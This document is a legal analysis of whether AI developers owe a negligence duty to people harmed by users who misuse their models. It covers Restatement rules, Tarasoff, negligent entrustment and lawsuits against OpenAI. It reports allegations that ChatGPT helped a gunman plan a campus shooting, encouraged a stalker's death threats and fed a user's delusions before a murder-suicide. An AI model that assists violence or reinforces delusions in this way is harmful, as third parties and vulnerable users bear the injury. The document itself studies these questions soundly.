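# Whether AI developers owe a duty to control users who misuse their models

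## How American tort law treats harm done by someone else

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation, and negligence is the tort of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The simplest negligence suit involves two parties, such as a careless driver and the pedestrian he hits. A suit over the misuse of an AI model involves three. The developer trained the model and either released it or serves it to users. A user deliberately or recklessly uses the model in a way that hurts somebody. The victim has no contract or other dealings with the developer. When the victim sues the developer, the court has to decide whether the developer owed the victim a duty of care over what its user did. If it owed none, the negligence claim fails, however careless the developer was.

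Vandana Joshi's suit against OpenAI is an example. On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two men at Florida State University in Tallahassee, including Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba, who was on campus for his employer, a food-service company. Joshi's federal complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that the accused gunman, the student Phoenix Ikner, planned the attack with the help of months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. It also alleges that he uploaded photographs of his guns and learned from the replies what they were and how to operate them. Ikner has pleaded not guilty. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesman as saying that ChatGPT gave factual information of a kind widely available in public sources and encouraged nothing illegal. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit.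 It argued that it had no way of knowing about the plan and no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

(Other defences could defeat Joshi even if OpenAI owed a duty. She expects the company to claim the federal immunity that protects websites from liability for what other people post, and the two sides are also arguing over the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Those are separate questions from duty.)

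### The elements of negligence

Joshi brings claims of negligence, gross negligence, strict products liability, negligent entrustment and wrongful death, according to News4Jax's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026). The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Products liability might apply too, but no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

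In *Ernest Quiroz Et Ux v. Alcoa Inc* (2018), the Arizona Supreme Court listed the usual elements a negligence plaintiff must prove: a duty to meet some standard of care, a breach of that standard, a causal connection between the breach and the injury, and actual damage. Causation includes both factual and proximate cause, which makes five elements in all. Factual cause depends on what would have happened without the breach, such as whether Chabba would have lived if OpenAI had taken proper care. Proximate cause limits liability further. According to H2O's *Proximate Cause*, a page from an open casebook for law students, courts regard some injuries as too unpredictable to hold a defendant responsible for them, even when the defendant's carelessness helped cause them.

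Judges decide whether a duty exists, usually for a whole category of cases. In Joshi's suit, the question is roughly whether a company that runs a chatbot owes care to the people its users may attack, and the answer will matter to later plaintiffs too. The jury decides breach, meaning whether the defendant failed to take reasonable care, when reasonable minds can differ on it (Steenson 2023, *Mississippi Law Journal*). A developer therefore has good reason to contest duty first. If the judge rules that there is no duty, every claim in that category fails, and no jury considers whether the company's safeguards were good enough.

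Courts disagree about whether the judge or the jury should decide foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. For many years Arizona judges, like those in most states, counted it as a factor in duty, as the Arizona Supreme Court noted in the same opinion. Steenson writes that the more recent approach leaves policy to the judge and foreseeability to the jury. The choice affects OpenAI's argument that it could not have known about the Florida plan. A judge who treats foreseeability as part of duty can accept that argument and end the case early, but one who follows the newer approach would ordinarily have to leave it to the jury, unless reasonable people could not disagree about the answer.

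### Creating a risk and failing to prevent one

*There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick, 2019) begins with a pedestrian who steps in front of a car. The driver must take reasonable care to avoid hitting her, but a bystander who sees the same thing has no legal obligation to do anything. Lawyers call a driver's carelessness misfeasance (doing something that creates a risk) and the bystander's inaction nonfeasance (failing to reduce a risk that someone else created). Misfeasance leads to liability far more often than nonfeasance does.

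The main modern statement of this rule is in the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, writes Restatements to summarize the common law, which is the law judges make case by case. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) quotes the key sections from a 2005 draft. Under Section 7(a), anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm "ordinarily has a duty to exercise reasonable care." Under Section 37, someone whose conduct created no such risk owes the victim no duty of care unless a court finds that one of the affirmative duties in Sections 38 to 44 applies. An affirmative duty is an obligation to act against a danger one did not create.

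Under Section 315 of the Second Restatement, from the 1960s, nobody has a duty to control another person's conduct to stop him from hurting someone, unless the defendant has a special relationship with either the person who does the harm or the person who suffers it. The Iowa Supreme Court applied the same principle in 1994 in Fiala v. Rains. A woman who knew that her ex-boyfriend was violently jealous met a date at a bar in their small town, and the ex-boyfriend turned up and beat the date. The court held that the injured man had no claim against her.

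As Goldberg and Zipursky explain the Third Restatement, the default in Section 7 applies if the defendant's own act generated the risk at least in part, and the default in Section 37 applies only if the risk came entirely from other people. "At least in part" is broad, since almost anyone who sells a criminal something useful has contributed a little to the danger. Stapleton (2009) points out that the drafters never define what it means to "create a risk", although the distinction depends on it. The requirement can still defeat a claim. Justices of the Iowa Supreme Court (2013) recalled an earlier case over electrical work, McCormick, in which the plaintiff lost partly because the defendant had created no risk of physical harm under Section 7(a).

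### Two ways to describe the same misuse

An AI developer can look like the bystander or like the driver, depending on which part of its conduct the victim picks out.

Families from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, are suing OpenAI over a failure to act. In February 2026 an eighteen-year-old there killed two relatives at home and then six people at a school. OpenAI had already banned the shooter's ChatGPT account because of worrying use, but the shooter had opened another, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). The families say that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the chats to police. The province has also sued. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports its allegation that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify law enforcement. The claim that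 OpenAI should have told police does not depend on whether ChatGPT's output helped the shooter.

Joshi alleges both that OpenAI supplied a product that took part in planning a shooting and that it failed to build one that would alert a human to a specific threat.

What a victim must prove depends on which of the two descriptions she uses. If she complains of a failure to act, she must first establish an exception to Section 37. The most likely exception is a special relationship between developer and user, by analogy with the duty that courts have placed on therapists with dangerous patients (the Tarasoff case, and now Section 41 of the Third Restatement). She must then show that a reasonable company would have done more, given what the developer knew or should have known, and that doing more would have prevented the attack. Prevention can be hard to prove because it depends on what the police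 would have done with a report and whether a determined user would have carried on regardless.

A victim who claims that the developer supplied the means of harm does not need to show a special relationship. She has to persuade the judge that serving or releasing the model created or increased the risk that someone would use it to hurt people. If she does, the ordinary duty of care applies, and the question becomes whether the safeguards were reasonable. Negligent entrustment, under Section 390 of the Second Restatement, is a narrower version that applies to suppliers who have reason to know that a particular recipient is dangerous. She must still prove that the model's help made a difference. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that releases a powerful system without carefully checking its potential for misuse.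 A criminal uses it to write a computer worm that he could not have written without the system, or with a properly safeguarded one. The paper describes it as plausible that the company would be liable.

Their example assumes causation, which is the hardest part of a case like Joshi's. If ChatGPT gave Ikner only what he could have found in a few minutes of searching, better safeguards might have changed nothing. Joshi's account of the morning shows how detailed the inquiry could become. She alleges that Ikner began with a shotgun, relying on ChatGPT's instructions, but it failed to fire and he went back to his car for a handgun. Advice about the shotgun can hardly have caused a death by handgun, but advice about the handgun, or about when the student union was busiest, might have.

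A victim may also be able to present an omission as part of a risky activity. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Behrendt v. Gulf Underwriters Insurance*, two justices' opinions disagreed about this. One read the Third Restatement to require the plaintiff to show an affirmative duty to act whenever the carelessness consists of an omission. The other read it to treat careless acts and careless omissions alike if the person's whole course of conduct created a risk. The second reading seems better, at least for drivers, since courts hold a driver liable for failing to brake without requiring a special relationship. On that reading, Joshi could argue that failing to flag Ikner's chats was a careless way of running ChatGPT. OpenAI would answer that policing customers is a separate activity from answering their questions. The outcome would depend largely on how broadly the judge describes the company's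 conduct.

How the developer releases a model also matters. A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, runs on servers that the developer controls. As Ramakrishnan describes it, the developer can watch for suspicious queries, verify who users are, adjust the model's behaviour and cut off access, though all of these measures are imperfect. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can download and run it. After that, the developer can't see how people use the model or withdraw the copies they have downloaded, and a user with modest skill can remove the safeguards with further training. It makes little sense to accuse the developer of ignoring chats it never saw, so the victim's complaint has to be about the decision to release the model or what the developer did beforehand.

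### When the user's crime breaks the chain

Even if the judge finds a duty and the jury finds carelessness, the developer can still argue that the user caused the harm. An intervening cause is a later act by someone else that may relieve the first wrongdoer of liability, and judges once gave such acts great weight. Goldberg and Zipursky illustrate the old approach with a train engineer who neglects to sound his horn at a crossing. A careless driver bumps a stopped car onto the tracks, and the train hits it. The engineer escapes liability even if the horn would have saved the victim, because the careless driver's wrong came between the engineer's own wrong and the injury.

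Most modern courts ask instead whether the later act was foreseeable. Under Sections 448 and 449 of the Second Restatement, as H2O summarises them, a crime does not cut off liability if it was a foreseeable consequence of the defendant's negligence, or if the likelihood of that crime was the reason the conduct was negligent. The Third Restatement reaches much the same result. Under Section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's misconduct or permits it. If Owen gives his car keys to a friend he knows is drunk, it is no defence that the friend did the driving. Section 34 limits liability to harms that "result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious."

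Another of Goldberg and Zipursky's examples shows how far Section 34 departs from the older view. A carelessly manufactured car stalls without warning on a railway line. In one version, an engineer maliciously drives a train into it. In another, a sinkhole swallows it. Under Section 34, the manufacturer is not liable in either version because nobody would have expected either event. The engineer's malice matters only to the extent that it makes his act surprising.

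A main reason to put safeguards on a chatbot is that some users will try to hurt people with it, so AI developers will find it hard to argue that violence by a user was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that many experts have warned of serious misuse and that the companies acknowledge the possibility, which will tend to make it foreseeable. A Colorado appeals court, in a ruling that the Colorado Supreme Court (2024) later summarised, held that even an intentional crime does not break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable and the harm was within the scope of the risks to be expected. The difficulty is deciding how broadly to define what had to be foreseeable. It was easy to foresee that some user, somewhere, would plan a shooting, but much harder to foresee this user and this campus. OpenAI's statement that it could not have known the shooter's plan is about the particular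 plot, whereas the plaintiffs will want to focus on the kind of harm.

Goldberg and Zipursky think that the Third Restatement misstates the law on this point. They argue that Sections 19, 34 and 37, read together, make anyone who carelessly raises the risk of another person's wrongdoing liable to the victim, with the jury dividing up the damages. A man who co-signs a car loan for a friend prone to road rage would then be liable to anyone the friend hits in a rage. Courts have refused to go that far, and an Illinois court rejected a similar claim. They say courts sometimes hold the more remote wrongdoer liable, but only on a limited set of grounds. If they are right about the cases, many judges will probably require more from a plaintiff than proof that a model made a crime somewhat more likely.

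### Fifty bodies of law

Each state has its own tort law, and a section of a Restatement becomes law only in the states that adopt it. Iowa's Supreme Court did so in Thompson v. Kaczinski. As Sloven (2015) recounts, the court endorsed a general duty of reasonable care, told Iowa judges to stop considering foreseeability when they decide duty, and replaced proximate cause with a test of whether the harm was among the foreseeable risks of the defendant's conduct. A plaintiff in another state may face quite different rules on the same facts.

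van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to divide over AI misuse much as they have divided over whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings. Ramakrishnan likewise regards the extent of a developer's liability for misuse as unsettled, though he rejects the view, which he attributes to some in the industry, that there should be none at all. Joshi's suit is in federal court only because the parties come from different states, so the judge will apply state tort law to it. In the Tumbler Ridge cases even the country is in dispute. OpenAI argues, Weichel reports, that the suits belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are and whose law and institutions they involve.

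## The argument that a developer must act on users it knows are dangerous

A victim who claims that a developer knew a user was dangerous and did nothing will probably rely on Section 41 of the Third Restatement, which applies to anyone in a special relationship with the person who does the harm.

### The relationships in Section 41

Section 41 lists four relationships: parent and dependent child, custodian and person in custody, employer and employee (when the job helps the employee cause the harm), and mental-health professional and patient. The first party in each pair owes third parties reasonable care regarding risks posed by the second party that arise within the scope of the relationship. A prison must take reasonable care to keep a violent inmate from escaping, but it isn't liable for what he does years after his release. A parent who took reasonable care is not liable just because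 the child hurt someone.

The drafters wrote that special relationships "include" these four, which leaves courts free to recognize others. But they declined to say when an ordinary physician must protect people other than the patient, such as those who could catch the patient's hepatitis or tuberculosis. Cardi (2009) quotes their explanation that the case law was "sufficiently mixed" to leave the question "to further development", and he thinks they got this wrong. Since the drafters would not commit themselves on doctors, a plaintiff can't expect much help from them on software companies.

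Parents, custodians and employers have power over the people they are responsible for controlling. A therapist who sees an outpatient for an hour a week has much less power over him, and owes the duty largely because of what the patient reveals. That makes the therapist the closest precedent for a company that can read what its customer types but can't confine him.

### Tarasoff and the therapist's duty

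The therapist's duty comes from Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians decided he should be confined, and they notified the campus police. The police found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her, as Lior recounts in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026). Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

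Her parents sued the clinicians and the police. The court held that once a therapist determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the facts, that might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

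The claim against the police failed. The officers had also heard about the threat and had detained Poddar, but the court found that they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff. This part of the case gets less attention than the rest, but it complicates the argument for extending the duty to AI developers, because a plaintiff must show a special relationship as well as knowledge of the threat.

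In 1985 California's legislature passed a statute that Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, describes as codifying the Tarasoff principle. The statute also narrowed the principle by making a psychotherapist liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist who merely should have spotted the danger is not liable. Since a 2013 amendment, the duty has been simply to "protect", and a therapist satisfies it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and law enforcement.

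Lior counts 29 states that now have a mandatory duty to warn or protect. Another 17 have a permissive rule, under which therapists may disclose a threat but need not, and four have neither. Only ten of the states that recognize the duty base it on case law. In most of the country, then, legislatures created the duty for clinicians, and a judge who extended it to chatbots would go beyond what the legislature chose to cover.

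Courts have also disagreed about how far the duty goes. In *Avitia v. Crisis Preparation and Recovery Inc* (2023), the Arizona Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Justice Bolick, that mental-health professionals owe a duty to third parties because of public policy and their special relationship with the patient, not because the harm was foreseeable. In Rhode Island, Justice Flaherty concluded in *Zaida Santana et al. v. Rainbow Cleaners, Inc., et al* that, on the record before the court, a community mental health center had not assumed a duty to control an outpatient and prevent his violence.

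### Lior's proposal for AI companies

Lior argues that courts should recognize a similar but narrow duty for AI companies. She reads Tarasoff as placing the duty on someone who has special knowledge of the risk posed by a person for whom they are particularly responsible, and she thinks this idea can extend to new relationships. A company that runs a chatbot may have such knowledge, since people tell chatbots things they might otherwise tell a therapist.

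Lior's second argument is about confidentiality. A therapist who warns a victim has to break a promise of confidentiality to the patient, and much of the controversy over Tarasoff has been about that breach. An AI company has made no comparable promise to its users. Some scholars have proposed treating technology companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties of loyalty to the people whose data they hold, but the idea has not caught on widely. Lior concludes that weak privacy protection online, which people usually regard as a failing of the law, makes a duty to disclose easier to justify.

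She would limit the duty to conversations that a company's automated systems flag as potentially dangerous. The company would have to take reasonable steps, such as restricting the account or, in extreme cases, alerting the authorities or an emergency contact the user has named. She worries that a broader duty would produce false alarms and might encourage companies to stop monitoring. One advantage of her approach is that a court could apply it without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product or what exactly is wrong with its design.

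The confidentiality argument removes an objection to the duty but doesn't supply a reason for it. Confidentiality is also part of what makes a therapist's relationship with patients special, because patients speak frankly to someone who has promised to keep their secrets. The less confidentiality a chatbot company has promised its users, the more it resembles any other business that holds information about its customers, and holding such information doesn't give most businesses a duty to strangers.

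Her argument from knowledge is better, but she needs to explain why OpenAI bears a "particular responsibility" for a ChatGPT user when the campus police in Tarasoff bore none for Poddar, whom they had just detained. The best answer is probably that the officers had a single encounter with Poddar, whereas a chatbot company may have months of intimate conversation with a user, on a service that it designed and makes money from.

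### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

Lior begins with the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which suits her argument because people at OpenAI had looked at the shooter's account. One of the lawsuits that Bond describes in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) alleges that in June 2025 the company's automated systems flagged the account, which belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, for "gun violence activity and planning". Staff reviewed the conversations, and OpenAI closed the account. The company considered calling the police but decided against it because it judged that the conversations did not meet its threshold for a report, which was evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others.

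The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Complaints from September 2026 also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that public relations had played no part in the decision and that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved.

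OpenAI says it didn't know about Van Rootselaar's second account until after the attack, which came on February 10, 2026, eight months after its systems flagged the first one. After killing her mother and younger brother, she killed five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, injured about two dozen other people and then killed herself. OpenAI went to the police afterwards. In the spring its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police to the banned account, as The Canadian Press recalls in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). (An apology of this kind does not establish a legal duty. People can regret not doing things that the law never required of them.)

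Within a month, the parents of Maya Gebala, a twelve-year-old whom Van Rootselaar shot three times and who has a catastrophic brain injury, filed the first suit in the British Columbia Supreme Court. They alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan a mass casualty event and that the chatbot had served as the shooter's trusted confidante, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). In April, seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. Thirty people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The province filed its own suit later that month.

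### The failure-to-warn claim and OpenAI's answer

M.G. v. OpenAI, the federal suit brought for Gebala, includes a failure-to-warn count, which mainly alleges that OpenAI knew enough in June 2025 to be obliged to tell the police. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed therapist to the shooter. If a court accepted that, the plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI was already in the fourth relationship listed in Section 41, because it had taken on a therapist's role without the qualifications. They would then not need to persuade the court to add a fifth relationship to the list.

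In California, the therapist allegation could lead to a software company being treated more harshly than a psychiatrist. The 1985 statute protects only psychotherapists as state law defines them. A company that is enough like a therapist to owe the Tarasoff duty, but isn't a psychotherapist under the statute, might face the duty in its original, broader form. It could then be liable for dangers it should have noticed as well as for threats a user made. A judge might well see that disparity as a reason not to extend the duty to software companies.

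OpenAI denies any such duty in its motion to dismiss, a less redacted version of which became public on December 7, 2026. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company argues that the law did not require it to report the shooter's conversations or her crimes to the police. It rejects the comparison with psychotherapists, who have a special duty to warn when a patient makes an explicit threat against a particular target.

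OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help. The plaintiffs claim that an update in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that after a series of safety responses, she complained about the new version and said she would use other AI tools. It says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent.

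These figures bear on breach and causation much more than on duty, and they could also help the plaintiffs. It is unusual for a chatbot to refuse one user's requests 1,800 times, and the plaintiffs can ask why so many refusals did not lead someone to look at the account again. OpenAI could answer that an automatic refusal doesn't mean any employee knew about it. That may be right, but much then depends on whether the duty covers only what the company's staff actually knew or also what they could have learned from its systems.

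### How well the therapist analogy holds up

The Tarasoff court relied on therapists' professional training. The standards of the profession determine what a therapist should have noticed, and no equivalent profession exists for chatbot moderation. Lior concedes that even trained psychotherapists struggle to predict violence and asks how developers or moderators could be expected to do it.

Her concern is a strong objection to a duty to work out which users are dangerous, but a much weaker one when a company has already looked at the evidence and reached a conclusion. One of the September complaints describes the OpenAI staff who wanted to contact the police as "trained threat-assessment professionals", and Kwon himself says that the company's teams consult experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. If the plaintiffs can prove that those staff judged the threat credible, OpenAI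 would struggle to argue that it lacked the expertise to do so. If the reviewers were in fact unsure, the objection regains most of its force.

The lack of an identifiable victim is a bigger problem for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. Lior says that Poddar identified his victim by name, but the court's opinion describes an unnamed girl whom the therapist could readily have identified as Tarasoff. So the original case did not require a name, but it did involve a particular person whom somebody could have warned. The allegations about June 2025 refer to unspecified "real people", and it is not clear that anyone reading the account then could have worked out that a school in Tumbler Ridge was at risk.

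Some states do not require plaintiffs to show that the dangerous person had named a victim. Jan DeMeerleer, an outpatient of a Washington psychiatrist for nine years, expressed homicidal thoughts but never named Rebecca Schiering or her children as possible victims. He then murdered her and her nine-year-old son. The Washington Supreme Court nevertheless held in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* that the psychiatrist had a special relationship with him and had to act with reasonable care. Under that approach, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would not need to show that the shooter had named anyone. Dropping the requirement also makes some sense when the complaint is about a failure to call the police, because they can visit a suspect without knowing whom she means to attack.

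Another suit against OpenAI comes closer to the facts of Tarasoff. A woman suing anonymously in San Francisco says her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her and that it encouraged him to send her death threats. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), she alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and shut it down. She says a human reviewer restored it the next day, although the chat logs contained the names of people he was targeting. She also says she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse and it failed to act. OpenAI says it suspended the account on the day it first heard of the situation, in April 2026. If her account is accurate, OpenAI had reviewed his account and had heard from a victim who identified herself. A court that finds no duty to protect her is unlikely to find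 a duty to protect a stranger at a school.

A plaintiff can use this argument only if a company has a special relationship with its users. The closest online precedent, Dyroff v. Ultimate Software, favors the company. A man used a social website to find heroin, bought some laced with fentanyl from another user, and died. His mother sued the website's operator. The trial judge found no special relationship between the site and its users. In 2019 the federal appeals court that covers California agreed that the operator had owed the man no duty, reasoning that the site's recommendations and notifications had treated all content alike and had not created the risk.

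Dyroff differs from the Tumbler Ridge cases. The website passed on messages that its users had written, whereas ChatGPT composes its own replies. The case was also mainly about the federal immunity for websites, so duty was a second reason for the same result. And the operator had not singled out the dealer, reviewed his conversations and discussed whether to call the police. Still, a judge who thinks of ChatGPT as a website with millions of customers will find Dyroff persuasive, because a relationship that a company has with every customer is hard to call special.

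The California Supreme Court's 2021 decision in Brown v. USA Taekwondo sets the order in which California judges must consider the arguments. Young athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued the sport's governing body and the United States Olympic Committee. The court held that a plaintiff who claims a defendant failed to protect her must first establish a special relationship or some other basis for an affirmative duty. If she does, the judge then weighs policy considerations, such as foreseeability and the burden on the defendant, which can limit or remove the duty but can't create one.

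This is a serious difficulty for Lior's proposal in California, where most of these companies are based. Many of her best points are about policy, such as the small loss of confidentiality and the value of clear rules, and a judge there would not consider them until the plaintiff had shown a special relationship. But the outcome in Brown gives plaintiffs some support. The claim against USA Taekwondo survived, unlike the one against the Olympic Committee. The lower court had found a special relationship between USA Taekwondo and the coach because the organization registered coaches and could bar them from competitions. An AI company also registers its users and can ban them. However, barring a coach from competitions cuts him off from the athletes, while banning someone from ChatGPT doesn't keep her away from a school, which weakens the comparison.

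### Where the lawsuits stand

The rulings reported so far do not decide whether an AI developer owes a duty to the people its users attack. In the most recent ruling in the Tumbler Ridge litigation, on December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the shooter's chat logs over OpenAI's objections, allowing narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. Two of her remarks may matter later. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT, which gives some support to the view that confidentiality is a weak obstacle to such a duty. She also wrote that a "central issue" was how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health, the part of the case where the chatbot looks most like a therapist.

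In another case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly fed his delusions about her. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and hers sued in state court. OpenAI asked the federal court to pause or dismiss the suit there because of the state case. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026 (date from Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*, 2025), because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). He did not consider whether OpenAI had owed anyone a duty. The order in the stalking case was similarly limited. It kept the man's account locked until a further hearing and required OpenAI to hand over his chat logs.

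Corley may never have to decide the question either. OpenAI has asked her to send the suits to Canada, arguing that a California court can't compel evidence from the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials there, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). She could grant that request without ruling on duty. A British Columbia court would then probably decide the issue under Canadian negligence law, and its ruling would not bind U.S. courts.

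## The argument that supplying the model creates the duty

A victim can avoid the dispute over special relationships by arguing that the developer was itself at fault for supplying the model to the user, or for supplying it without proper safeguards. Anyone whose own conduct creates a risk ordinarily owes reasonable care to the people it endangers.

The narrow version of the argument applies when a developer supplies a model to a particular user it has reason to think dangerous. Lawyers call this negligent entrustment, and courts have decades of experience with it. The broad version holds that a developer must take reasonable care not to enable foreseeable misuse by anyone.

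### Section 390 and the gun sellers

Under Section 390 of the Second Restatement, the victim must show that the defendant supplied, directly or through a third person, a chattel (a movable piece of property) for someone else to use. The defendant must have known, or had reason to know, that that person was likely to use it in a way that created an unreasonable risk of physical harm. The victim must be someone the defendant should have expected the use to endanger, and the harm must result from that use.

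The drafters' comments also cover a person who could use the thing safely but "has a propensity or fixed purpose to misuse it", although the text's phrase "youth, inexperience, or otherwise" suggests an incapable user more than one who intends harm.

In December 1987, Thomas Knapp bought a rifle and bullets at a Florida K-Mart after drinking, by his own account, a fifth of whiskey and a case of beer that day. He couldn't fill in the federal form legibly, so the clerk filled in another and had him initial the answers. Knapp then followed his ex-girlfriend, Deborah Kitchen, from a bar, rammed the car she was in and shot her, leaving her quadriplegic. The clerk testified that Knapp had not seemed drunk. A jury found K-Mart negligent, but an appeals court reversed because it thought Florida's gun statutes ruled out the claim. The Florida Supreme Court disagreed in 1997. *Kitchen v. K-Mart Corporation*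 (FindLaw) applied Section 390 to the sale of a gun to a drunk customer and based the duty on the danger that such a sale creates.

The seller in *Delana v. CED Sales, Inc* (2016), a Supreme Court of Missouri case, had much clearer notice. Janet Delana telephoned a gun shop and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her daughter, Colby Weathers. She told him that Weathers was severely mentally ill and had tried to kill herself after buying a gun there the month before, and she gave him her daughter's full name, birthdate and social security number. Two days later he sold Weathers a gun, and within an hour she had killed her father with it. The trial judge ruled that Missouri did not recognize negligent entrustment claims against sellers. The Supreme Court reversed in a unanimous opinion, the Kansas City radio station KCUR (2016) reported. Under Section 390, the court said, a defendant can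 be liable for supplying the thing whether the transaction was a sale, a lease or a loan.

(Neither ruling settled whether the seller had to pay. Both courts sent the case back for further proceedings.)

The court also held that a 2005 federal statute barred Delana's ordinary negligence claim. The statute gives gun sellers broad immunity from suits over criminal misuse of their products, but her negligent entrustment claim survived because Congress had made an exception for it. The statute covers firearms and ammunition, so it doesn't stop anyone from suing an AI developer for ordinary negligence. But the exception shows how widely people accept the narrow claim, since even a Congress determined to protect the gun industry left sellers liable for supplying customers they had reason to think were dangerous.

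### The Tumbler Ridge entrustment count

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also plead negligent entrustment, on the basis that the shooter returned to ChatGPT on a second account after OpenAI had deactivated the first.

OpenAI can object that ChatGPT is not a chattel, because the model stays on the company's servers and the user receives only its answers. The objection would be weaker if OpenAI had given the user the model's weights, as it reportedly did for Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ramakrishnan quotes a news report of OpenAI representatives arriving there with a model's weights in locked metal briefcases.

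The closest guidance comes from products liability cases on whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida held in Garcia v. Character Technologies that a chatbot was a product, and a Missouri appeals court said the same of Lyft's ride-hailing app. A California trial court had earlier decided that social media platforms were not products, though it let the negligence claims against them proceed. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state bill that would designate the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

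A judge who accepts that a chatbot is a product will probably also accept that it can be a chattel. If the judge does not, the plaintiffs can plead the same facts as ordinary negligence, since negligent entrustment is a specialized form of negligence. The objection may therefore weaken their case less than it first appears to.

They have a better answer on supply. The drafters' comments extend Section 390 to lenders and donors as well as sellers, so it wouldn't matter if the shooter had paid nothing. A hosted model also fits the rule better than a gun does in one respect. A gun seller hands over the weapon once, and nothing he learns later can make that sale careless. Ramakrishnan describes the release of a closed model as continuous deployment. If each conversation is a new act of supply, what the developer has already learned about a user counts against it when it serves her again.

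*Williams v. Bumpass*, a 1990 Florida appeals court decision, offers some support. A bystander fetched a gun for its owner during a fistfight he was in. She argued that she could not have entrusted him with a gun that wasn't hers, but the court disagreed. So a person can be liable for returning a weapon to someone who had it before. The closest AI parallel is the San Francisco stalking suit, in which the plaintiff alleges that a human reviewer at OpenAI restored her ex-boyfriend's account a day after the company's systems had shut it down.

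Knowledge is harder for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs to prove. Before June 2025, so far as the public allegations show, OpenAI had no more reason to worry about the shooter than about any other user. After its staff reviewed her account that month, it arguably had reason to think her dangerous, but it closed the account and so stopped supplying her, at least through that account. If it had left the account open, the case would look much like Delana. The count instead depends on her second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack.

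Much may depend on the words "reason to know". Under the Second Restatement, a person has reason to know something if a reasonable person with the same information would infer it. This doesn't require him to investigate. "Should know" is broader and can include a duty to find out. Courts have not kept the two standards separate. The Florida court in *Kitchen* referred to a buyer who the seller "knows or should know" is drunk, and the Supreme Court of Missouri referred to "actual or constructive knowledge".

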